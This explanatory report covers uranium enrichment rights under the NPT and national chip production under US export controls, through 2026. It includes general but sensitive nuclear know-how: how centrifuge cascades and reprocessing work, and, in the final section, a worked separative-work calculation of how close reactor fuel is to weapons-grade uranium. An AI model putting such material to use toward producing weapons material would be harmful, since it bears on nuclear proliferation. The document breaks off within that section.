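# Civilian grounds for sensitive technology: uranium enrichment rights and national chip production

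## What are the two technologies, and why does their civilian use matter?

Uranium enrichment and advanced chipmaking are civilian industries with strategic uses. An enrichment plant makes fuel for power reactors, and the same machines can make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. A leading-edge fab is a factory that makes logic chips using the newest or nearly newest manufacturing processes. It makes chips for phones, computers and data centres, and it can also make the processors that train large AI models and run military systems. A handful of governments and companies have each technology, and some refuse to sell it to certain buyers.

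Suppliers cannot refuse only the dangerous use of a technology. When they withhold a plant or machine, they also withhold the electricity or industry that the buyer says it wants. A refusal intended to stop a weapon therefore looks to the buyer like a refusal of development. The buying state usually answers with a civilian justification, the claim that it needs the capacity for ordinary economic use, whatever else the capacity makes possible. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reports that developing countries often make this complaint about nuclear export controls, though he sees little empirical evidence that the controls infringe their rights. For chips, the state concerned is mainly China, whose government adopted a policy in 2014 of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research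 Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A civilian justification may be sincere, a cover, or some of each, and the equipment looks much the same in every case.

### How enrichment and reprocessing work

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 readily sustains the chain reaction that most reactors depend on, and enrichment raises its share. The two isotopes react chemically in almost exactly the same way, so plant operators separate them by weight, which differs by little more than one per cent.

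The standard machine is the gas centrifuge. Operators first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when gently warmed. They feed the gas into a tall, thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum so fast that its wall moves faster than sound. The spin pushes the heavier molecules containing uranium-238 outward slightly more strongly, so the gas nearer the axis contains slightly more uranium-235. One pipe draws off the richer gas and another draws off the poorer gas. Each machine changes the mix only a little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. Each stage of the cascade sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

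Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium below 20 per cent counts as low-enriched, and anything from 20 per cent up counts as highly enriched. Some research reactors use fuel just under 20 per cent. A bomb made from 20 per cent uranium would be impractically large, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent, which is what "weapons-grade" usually means. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium if operators rearrange the pipes or feed the product through again. Enriching uranium for a power reactor already takes most of the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed to reach weapons grade.

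Reprocessing is another route to a weapon. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium, which ends up as about one per cent of the spent fuel. This fuel is so radioactive that nobody can go near it without heavy shielding, so reprocessing plants use remotely operated machines to chop up the fuel rods. Acid then dissolves them, and a solvent draws out the plutonium and the leftover uranium. The plutonium can go back into a reactor as new fuel when mixed with uranium, and a few kilograms of it are enough for a bomb.

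### How a leading-edge fab works

Chipmaking begins with quartz. Manufacturers purify and melt it, form it into cylinders of very pure silicon and slice these into thin wafers (Lee, 2026, *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). A chip factory then builds circuits on each wafer, layer by layer, from billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wiring between them. For each layer, machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the parts that the pattern leaves unprotected.

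The industry sorts fabs by process generation, with names such as 7, 5 or 3 nanometres. The names no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per calculation. This gives phones longer battery life and lets data centres do more computing with the same power supply.

Lithography, the printing step, is the main limit on how fine a chip's patterns can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines typically use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The immersion version adds a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the focus. When a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the fab can split it over several. Each extra step increases the risk of misalignment and defects, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre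 light and print the finest patterns in fewer steps. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. The most advanced are the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri. ASML told them in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Chinese fabs have had to rely on DUV. The best chip they had made by late 2025 was the Kirin 9030 Pro, designed by the Chinese company Huawei for its flagship phone and manufactured by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Lee reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged its performance to be close to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. The controls have left China behind, but its chips are still well within the range of performance that ordinary customers will buy.

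Large-scale AI needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as well as good logic chips. An AI accelerator, a chip designed to train or run AI models in data centres, sits idle if data reach it too slowly. Designers therefore place it beside HBM, a stack of memory chips with a very large number of connections running up through it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory so closely that they work almost as one chip. It may also let a firm group several chips to recover some of the performance lost by using older processes, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the possible ways around US controls. In its *Secure Line Readout* (2026), FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that wants Congress to act on chip production, treats memory, packaging and logic chips as the deciding components in China's effort to catch up.

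Chipmaking equipment, like centrifuges, has no separate civilian version. A fab that prints phone processors can print AI accelerators by using a different set of patterns.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. EUV lithography is the clearest example. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, applied the idea to both fields in the magazine Asterisk. For nuclear weapons, he wrote, the limiting factor is highly enriched uranium and plutonium, so the plants that produce them need special scrutiny. For AI, he thought it was most likely computing power, since outsiders can locate and observe large clusters of servers, though it is hard to tell whether their owners are using them for good or ill.

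The state that wants an export control does not always hold the chokepoint. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) centres on this point, arguing that the United States is strong in chip design but that its policy depends on production steps held by the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan.

The first big dispute over EUV arose after the Dutch government gave ASML a licence in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, US officials looked for a way to block the sale outright. American rules at the time applied to a foreign-made product only if US components made up more than 25 per cent of its value, and a Commerce Department audit found that the machine did not meet that threshold. Washington therefore had to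 persuade the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and in July 2019 Rutte received an American intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it, so the $150 million machine stayed in Europe.

A chokepoint can also weaken over time. Shah and colleagues cite a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese scientists, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. A prototype is far from a machine that a fab can run every day, but it is why any description of ASML as the "sole supplier" should include a date.

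### The nuclear bargain

The rules for enrichment and reprocessing rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article I commits them not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to get them. Article II commits all other parties not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires those parties to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and material accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect diversion from peaceful use. Article IV preserves the parties' right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, though states have argued about its scope since the 1960s. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament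 but sets no timetable.

The IAEA is older than the treaty and both promotes and polices nuclear technology. Its yearly spending on assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, by Goodman's figures, and much of that goes to uses unrelated to reactor fuel, such as cancer treatment. Its inspections were at first weaker than a reader of the treaty would expect. Robichaud explains in Asterisk that under a basic safeguards agreement, the state itself declares which materials and facilities the inspectors will see. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then drew up stricter rules, called the Additional Protocol, which bind only the roughly 140 states that accept them.

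After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines go beyond what the treaty requires and are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

### Chip controls since 2019

No equivalent of the NPT exists for chips. The nearest thing is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which its member states coordinate controls on dual-use goods, those with both commercial and military applications. It adds items only by consensus, Russia is a member, and its founding document rules out measures against any particular country. The United States has therefore acted mostly on its own authority and then pressed its allies to follow. The main steps, for which the Congressional Research Service gives a chronology up to September 2025, are these:

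- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so that companies needed a licence to sell it American goods.
- June 2019: The Dutch licence for an EUV sale to China lapsed.
- May 2020: The Commerce Department extended its rules to any firm, anywhere, that used US technology to make chips for Huawei.
- October 2022: The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making advanced chips, to China as a whole and not just to named companies.
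- July and September 2023: Japan and then the Netherlands began to enforce licence requirements on further chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: Washington tightened its limits to catch chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the 2022 thresholds.
- December 2024: New US rules covered HBM and the tools for advanced packaging.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw it, and nobody ever enforced it.
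- August 2025: The Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had restricted earlier that year, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: The Commerce Department extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended that rule in November 2025 and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
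- January 2026: The department began to consider sales to China of the more powerful H200 case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they pass through the United States for testing, an arrangement whose legality the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats as open to challenge.
- November 2026: A rule in force since the 19th requires a licence to supply AI chips to data centres, wherever they are, that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo or in Macau. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

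The sequence does not run in one direction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a long-term expansion that proceeds "in fits and starts". Some of the steps that look new are also less so than they seem: when Washington issued guidance in mid-2026 on chip sales to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, Beijing protested, but lawyers read it as a clarification of existing limits, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

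Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls months before enforcing them, and Chinese firms used the interval to buy chipmaking equipment. China's imports of this equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. A bill now before Congress would require allies to align with American controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament in late November 2026 that the bill goes much too far and could end ASML's business in China, according to Quell (2026), *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

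### What suppliers want to deny

The danger with uranium enrichment is that it can be used to make a nuclear weapon. Governments disagree about rights and intentions, but they agree on what a nuclear weapon is and which materials it needs, and inspectors can weigh and sample those materials.

Sources describe the purpose of chip controls differently, sometimes within the same document. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. The bureau justifies this on the grounds that such models could support military and intelligence work, from weapons development to cyber-espionage. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, describes the same rule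 as a step to limit China's ability to train its best AI models, without restricting that aim to military uses. The Congressional Research Service adds the economic aims of keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress towards a self-sufficient chip industry. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." These aims call for different controls. A government worried about weapons could let a Chinese hospital or retailer buy any chips it wanted, but a government intent on keeping its lead would have reason to refuse both.

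There is also no agreed level of AI capability at which the danger begins. Robichaud found no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe, and noted that many safety researchers worry as much about civilian systems as about military ones. American officials tried to make the chip case as clear as the nuclear one in October 2022, when they told US citizens and companies that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Allen and Goldston found that allied governments do not accept that interpretation. The November 2026 rule depends partly on purpose and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the bureau does not regard as the same kind of threat. Highly enriched uranium has so few civilian users that its presence alone raises questions, but AI accelerators are civilian products from the start, so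 an inspector who found ten thousand of them in a data centre would still have to ask what they were for.

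## Does the NPT give states a right to enrich uranium?

Uranium enrichment, unlike chipmaking, comes under a treaty, but governments disagree about what the treaty allows, partly because "the right to enrich" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the NPT does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state to enrich uranium. A stronger claim is that the state has a right to enrich which other governments must respect. The strongest is that those who own enrichment technology have a duty to share it.

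There is a strong case that the NPT permits states to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, but only a weak case that it obliges other states to supply enrichment technology. Whether the treaty protects such enrichment is harder to judge, and much of the current dispute over Iran is about that question.

### The wording of Article IV

Under the first paragraph of Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of every party to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Parties must exercise this right "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II".

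Lawyers call this wording a savings clause, because it preserves rights that states already had. In *Misinterpreting the NPT*, published in Arms Control Today, Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the treaty's 2000 review conference, calls such clauses a common feature of multilateral agreements. Goodman, a former State Department official, likewise holds that the treaty recognises the right as part of a state's wider sovereign right to use its resources, rather than granting it. This reading helps Iran more than it may seem to, because no general rule of international law stopped a state from enriching uranium before 1968, and a state keeps that freedom unless another article takes it away. But the freedom to enrich does not by itself oblige other states to supply the technology or materials.

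States have bargained this freedom away despite the word "inalienable". Henry Sokolski notes in *Getting Iran's right to enrich wrong* that the United Arab Emirates renounced fuel-making in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. Sokolski runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, and is among the most persistent critics of the supposed right.

The treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" or list the technologies that qualify. It comes closest to addressing enrichment in Article III, which covers exports of equipment for processing, using or producing "special fissionable material", a category that includes enriched uranium. Parties may provide such equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes only if the material is subject to safeguards. This rule suggests that the drafters thought making enriched uranium could sometimes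 be peaceful.

The phrase "without discrimination" caused little trouble during the negotiations. Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality", but Canada's delegate thought the existing phrase already meant that, according to Mohamed Shaker, a member of the Egyptian delegation who later wrote the standard history of the talks, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). The phrase is now awkward for any government that accepts enrichment in Japan or the Netherlands but opposes it elsewhere. It is less awkward if the state whose enrichment is opposed has broken its safeguards agreement, since that state is no longer in the same position as the others.

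Shaker reads "in conformity with Articles I and II" narrowly, to mean that states must observe the bans on transferring and acquiring nuclear explosives. Brazil twice tried and failed to extend Article IV to explosives for civil engineering. Goodman thinks states must also comply with the safeguards required by Article III, so in his view a secret programme loses Article IV's protection. Article IV does not mention Article III, but Sokolski (2010) points out in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the 2000 review conference did when it restated the condition.

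Claims to technology rest on the second paragraph. All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" and have a right to take part in it. Those able to help must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, with consideration for poorer countries. The paragraph does not specify who decides what is possible.

### What the negotiators said

Delegates drew up the treaty mainly in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and wrote the drafts. Article II was to ban the "manufacture" of nuclear weapons, but it was unclear where manufacture began. The Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, compared it to a long ladder and asked on which of its "rungs" the ban should fall. She thought a ban on only the final act would come too late, but that investigating politicians' early thinking or scientists' laboratory work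 would be difficult and intrusive. She wondered whether negotiators could find a point in the middle.

Industrial states without nuclear weapons feared that the ban on manufacturing them might also cover earlier steps that had civil uses. In November 1967 the Swiss government sent the co-chairs a note saying that it interpreted "manufacture" to exclude civil uranium mining, uranium enrichment and extraction of plutonium from used fuel. The Swiss suggested that the treaty's drafters could confirm this.

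During the Senate's hearings in 1968, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, answered questions about Article II in a written statement that Shaker reproduces. Foster said that "manufacture" could not be fully defined, but he gave examples. Building a prototype bomb would be a breach, as would making components that had no use except in a bomb. Enriching uranium, or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme, would not in itself be a breach "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". Goodman reports that the United States told other delegations the same thing during the negotiations. He treats its statements as authoritative because the Americans and Soviets wrote the text together.

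That seems fair on whether the treaty permits enrichment. A government that was trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and had written half of the treaty told its legislature that safeguarded enrichment was compatible with it. But Foster also said that facts showing an activity was meant to acquire a bomb would point to a breach, and that safeguards would help ease suspicion but not settle the matter.

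Critics point instead to 1967, when several developing countries unsuccessfully proposed amendments to guarantee access to "the entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enrichment and reprocessing. Sokolski writes that the Swedish, British and Burmese representatives explained why these failed: making fuel brings a state so close to a bomb that inspectors could not detect a diversion in time. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, add that delegates who raised this danger were assured that the committee would deal with it later, but it never did. These interventions show that some governments saw the problem, but not that they won the argument. Myrdal's remark, as Shaker quotes it, is a question about where to draw the line, and Foster's answer put safeguarded enrichment on the permitted side.

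Negotiators fought harder over the second paragraph. The draft of August 1967 included only a right to take part in exchanges of information. Nigeria's delegate objected that this right would mean little if those with something to offer need not join in, and he wanted an undertaking to facilitate the exchange. Italy, which had little fuel of its own, wanted the paragraph to include the supply of nuclear materials and equipment. Shaker writes that Italians had not forgotten how hard it was to obtain German coal during the Second World War. The United States at first thought both changes unnecessary. The final text partly met both requests by adding the undertaking and extending the exchange to equipment and materials.

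The UN General Assembly then commended the treaty in a resolution that went further. According to its preamble, signatories would be able to acquire "equipment for the processing, use and production of nuclear material for peaceful purposes". This is the best evidence in the record for a claim on suppliers, but the preamble to a resolution is not binding, and this language does not appear in the treaty.

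American officials described the undertaking very differently to different audiences. At the General Assembly, the US representative called it a commitment to action by the nuclear powers and others able to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and might expect something in return. According to Goodman's account of the record, the United States made clear that the undertaking would not override its export laws or intellectual property rights, or compel anyone to supply technology.

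Some of the states that wanted enrichment technology evidently did not think they had secured it in the treaty. At a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968, two months after the treaty opened for signature, Switzerland called for access to technology that its owners had kept secret, "in particular that relating to uranium enrichment". Spain's delegate argued that withholding such knowledge was contrary to the spirit of Article IV. He would have had a stronger argument if the text of the article had supported his claim.

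### Can fuel-making be peaceful if inspectors cannot catch a diversion in time?

Sokolski and Squassoni base their argument on the limits of inspection as well as on what the drafters left out. They begin with the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, in which American officials and scientists concluded that enrichment and plutonium recycling were too close to bomb-making for inspection to be a reliable safeguard. Inspectors can watch an enrichment plant, but by the time they are sure that something is wrong, it may be too late to prevent a bomb. On this argument, recognising a right to make fuel means pretending that somebody could stop its misuse.

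In his 2010 book, Sokolski bases a reading of the treaty on this point. He argues that states must exercise their right in conformity with the ban on making weapons, which implies accepting safeguards, whose purpose is to prevent diversion. If inspectors cannot detect a diversion early enough for anyone to intervene, the activity does not meet that condition, and a state cannot claim that Article IV protects it as peaceful. The same book includes Robert Zarate's chapter *The Three Qualifications of Article IV's "Inalienable Right"*, whose title reflects the same concern with conditions on the right.

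Sokolski also argues that a state can claim a share only of nuclear energy's benefits, and that an unprofitable plant provides none. His precedent is Article V, under which the nuclear powers were to share the potential benefits of "peaceful nuclear explosions". In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use these to dig canals and mine. Conventional explosives turned out to be cheaper once the cost of cleaning up radioactive debris was included, and India's 1974 test made the idea look like a cover for developing weapons. No state has applied for such an explosion or offered one. The promise lapsed without an amendment to the treaty, and Sokolski thinks governments could let the supposed right to make fuel lapse in a similar way.

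The right in Article IV depends on an activity's purpose, and a plant that makes reactor fuel has a peaceful purpose even if its owner could later change it. The article also doesn't require the activity to make money. If it did, somebody would have to audit every national nuclear programme, including those of France and the United States. Peaceful nuclear explosions, which Article V covers, are a poor precedent for denying a right to enrich. Governments gave them up because nobody wanted them any more, not because of a clever reading of the treaty, whereas reactor operators buy enriched uranium every year.

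The argument is stronger as policy than as law. If detection is too slow, governments have a reason to agree on a new rule. In June 2026 Sokolski proposed that parties should not help additional non-nuclear-weapon states to enrich or reprocess, though existing enrichers could continue. The proposal is coherent, but other states would call such a cutoff discriminatory.

### Is the treaty a contract?

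Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2011 book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Wulf's article, a hostile review of the book, sets out his argument at length. The superpowers' early drafts covered only the spread of weapons. Other states would not accept such a treaty, so the negotiators added peaceful use in Article IV and disarmament in Article VI. Joyner concludes that the treaty is a contract with three equal purposes. If the non-nuclear states gave up weapons in return for access to nuclear energy, suppliers who demand extra concessions, such as a promise not to enrich, are withholding part of what they promised in return.

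Wulf replies that non-nuclear states joined the treaty for assurance about their own neighbours, not as a favour to the nuclear powers. In 1995 the parties had to decide whether to make the treaty permanent or renew it every 25 years. Wulf recalls a West African official saying beforehand that his country was not then worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions, but could not know whether it would be in 25 years. Wulf also argues that the treaty's wording ranks peaceful use below Articles I and II. Those articles contain flat prohibitions, while Article IV only has the parties "facilitate" what is "possible" and requires peaceful use to conform to the first two articles.

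Wulf has the stronger argument on the text. But he relies heavily on the word "nonproliferation" in the treaty's title, and he concedes that the United States insisted for decades on equal time for nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful use at international meetings. A government that calls peaceful use a pillar of the treaty should expect other states to base claims on it. Even so, Joyner's reading bears mostly on supply, because a state that builds a plant with its own technology needs no contract with anyone.

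### The Iranian and Non-Aligned reading

Iran makes the fullest claim to protection. In May 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran "has every right to possess the full nuclear fuel cycle" as a founding signatory, according to Iran International's *Demanding end to enrichment erodes chances of a deal, Araghchi warns US*. He pointed out that several other parties in Asia, Europe and South America enrich uranium while rejecting nuclear weapons. This comparison is his best argument because it relies only on the explicit words "without discrimination" in Article IV and a list of countries that already enrich.

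Many developing countries, which often act together in the Non-Aligned Movement, go further and argue that the "fullest possible exchange" means access to the whole fuel cycle and that the treaty does not distinguish between "sensitive" and ordinary technologies. Some also hold that other states must respect a country's decisions about its own fuel. The General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament took a similar position, calling for respect for each country's choices and fuel-cycle policies. Shaker considered that year's new US restrictions on sensitive exports contrary to the letter and spirit of Article IV.

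The usual reply to Iran points to its conduct. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 the agency's board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Goodman argues that a state can no longer be presumed to have peaceful purposes after such a breach. This answers Araghchi's comparison with Brazil or Japan without denying that either may enrich. But it also implies that a state could claim the same treatment again if it restored confidence in its declarations.

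### Can silence, failed amendments and later practice settle it?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the ordinary rules for reading a treaty. It is newer than the NPT, but courts treat its rules of interpretation as custom that binds all states. A reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The reader also considers later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". The negotiating record is a supplementary aid that can confirm a meaning, or settle one when the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result.

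A treaty's silence on a subject normally leaves states free to act. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. American officials took the same approach in the 1960s when they told their allies that the NPT "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". On this principle, the treaty's silence on enrichment supports permission to enrich, but it cannot support a duty to supply, because a duty needs a legal source. Sokolski and Squassoni are correct that no article mentions a right to make fuel, but the same is true of a right to build a power reactor, which hardly anyone doubts.

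A failed amendment is not strong evidence of what the drafters intended, because delegates vote down proposals for different reasons. The United Arab Republic (now Egypt) wanted Article II to forbid non-nuclear states from helping one another build bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to add the words, arguing that such help would breach the treaty anyway, so their refusal did not mean they approved of it. The fuel-cycle amendments could likewise have failed because the drafters opposed enrichment, or because they thought guarantees unnecessary or imprudent. There is less doubt about supply, because the United States said openly that it would not let the treaty compel exports.

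Later practice supports the same conclusion. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon parties, and the other parties have treated them as members in good standing, which is good evidence that the parties agree enrichment is permitted. On supply, Wulf observes that all exporters have attached conditions to their sales, and that the parties knew this when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. Because suppliers with and without nuclear weapons have followed this practice, it is very hard to maintain that the parties ever agreed on an unconditional duty to supply, although knowing about the conditions is not the same as agreeing to them, and developing countries kept objecting.

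State practice is mixed on whether the NPT protects enrichment. Senior officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly conceded that Iran had a right to enrich, which Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge but regard as a blunder. In 2010 Sokolski went further, saying that most foreign ministries believed states had a broad right to any safeguarded activity with a civilian use. The later American position does not erase the earlier one, because one government cannot change a treaty's meaning for everyone. But the concession did not make the right absolute. The UN Security Council can restrict a country's nuclear activities under the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, and it has done so for Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

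Iran claims that sanctions and attacks on its nuclear sites violate its rights under the NPT. The treaty bans neither. If bombing a safeguarded plant is illegal, the clearer grounds are the laws of war and the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force. Both would apply whether or not Article IV covered enrichment.

### The dispute in 2026

On 29 April 2026, at the NPT's eleventh review conference in New York, the US representative, Christopher Yeaw, called Iran's "inalienable right" to enrich "imaginary". That is accurate if he meant that the treaty doesn't name such a right or entitle states to other countries' technology, but wrong if he meant that it forbids safeguarded enrichment. The United States did not hold firmly to his position for long. On 12 May, by Sokolski's account, President Trump declared that Iran could enrich after a moratorium.

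The conference failed to produce an agreed text that either side could cite. Even an agreed text might not have settled much, since Wulf regards the final documents of review conferences as political commitments without legal force, while Joyner thinks they can guide interpretation. Before the conference, Goodman considered the argument over rights both bitter and pointless, because the only wording everyone can agree on is the treaty's own. He expected the sticking points to be Israeli and American attacks on Iranian facilities, and US objections to language on climate change and sustainable development. Amending the treaty would not settle the dispute either. An amendment needs ratification by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only those that ratify it.

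The positions did not change. In October, Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reported, Russia's envoy to the IAEA dismissed an American call for Iran to abandon its programme and upheld Iran's "inalienable right" (*Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’*, 2026). Later that month, Iran's envoy told the General Assembly that no state could rewrite the treaty (PressTV, *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy*, 2026).

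António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, had suggested a bargain in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, and the United States would accept Iran's right to civilian enrichment (outlined in The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*). At the Doha Forum, on the weekend of 5 and 6 December, he said that NPT members had the right to enrich up to "three point something percent". Most listeners took this as support for Iran, but Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna told him he was wrong.

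Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, agrees with Iran that the treaty sets no percentage limit on enrichment. Guterres did not explain his 3 per cent figure, but analysts think he may have had in mind the 3.67 per cent cap in the 2015 nuclear deal, which bound only Iran. In PressTV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), the mission also denied that any other binding instrument sets a 3 per cent ceiling. That is true, but the Security Council resolutions that came back into force in September 2025, over the objections of Iran, Russia and China, require Iran to suspend enrichment altogether.

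On 7 December Iran added that it was not for Secretary-General Guterres to recognise its right or set the level of enrichment, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026). This follows from the savings clause, because if the right comes from sovereignty, Guterres could not confer or cap it.

The mission gave two examples of peaceful enrichment above his figure: 20 per cent for medical and industrial isotopes, and more than 20 per cent for naval propulsion. Isotope production is a recognised civilian use. Naval propulsion is a stranger example because submarines are military. Article II bans only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so a state may build a submarine reactor, and the standard safeguards agreement lets it withdraw the fuel from inspection. The treaty can therefore permit enrichment for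 a navy without Article IV protecting it as a "peaceful purpose".

Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, had used the same reasoning to defend enrichment to 60 per cent, a level that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called nearly weapons-grade. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran: Enriching Uranium at 60% Does Not Violate NPT* quotes him as saying that the treaty does not restrict the level of enrichment. He is right that the treaty sets no numerical limit. But the test that Foster gave the Senate in 1968 is whether the facts point to a bomb, and enrichment far beyond what a state's reactors can use is one such fact.

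## How does a civilian fuel programme become a weapons option?

A state that can enrich uranium has a latent capability: it could quickly make the material for a weapon in facilities built for another stated purpose. A state is hedging if it deliberately keeps this capability as an option it has not decided to use. Robichaud, in Asterisk, counts two dozen countries that keep some nuclear capability as a hedge, and nine that have the bomb. Hedging is hard to identify from the plants alone, because a plant that really does fuel power reactors gives its owner a larger weapons option than a small plant built for bombs.

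### Most of the enrichment work comes early

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), using a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. To find the work a plant has done, engineers calculate V for the product, the waste and the feed, and multiply each by its mass in kilograms. They then add the results for the product and waste and subtract the result for the feed.

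Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. The waste, known as tails, contains 0.3 per cent. The total amount of uranium-235 does not change, so the plant needs (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium, and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The work is 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

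By the same method, a kilogram of 4.5 per cent reactor fuel takes only 6.2 SWU. A plant would need 21.4 kilograms of that fuel, which took 133 SWU to make, to produce the kilogram of 90 per cent uranium. The remaining enrichment takes another 60 SWU, so making ordinary reactor fuel is about 69 per cent of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

| Enrichment level | SWU per kg, from natural uranium | Kg needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
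|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 4.7 | 26.6 | 64% |
| 4.5% | 6.2 | 21.4 | 69% |
| 20% | 38 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 60% | 125 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 193 | 1 | 100% |

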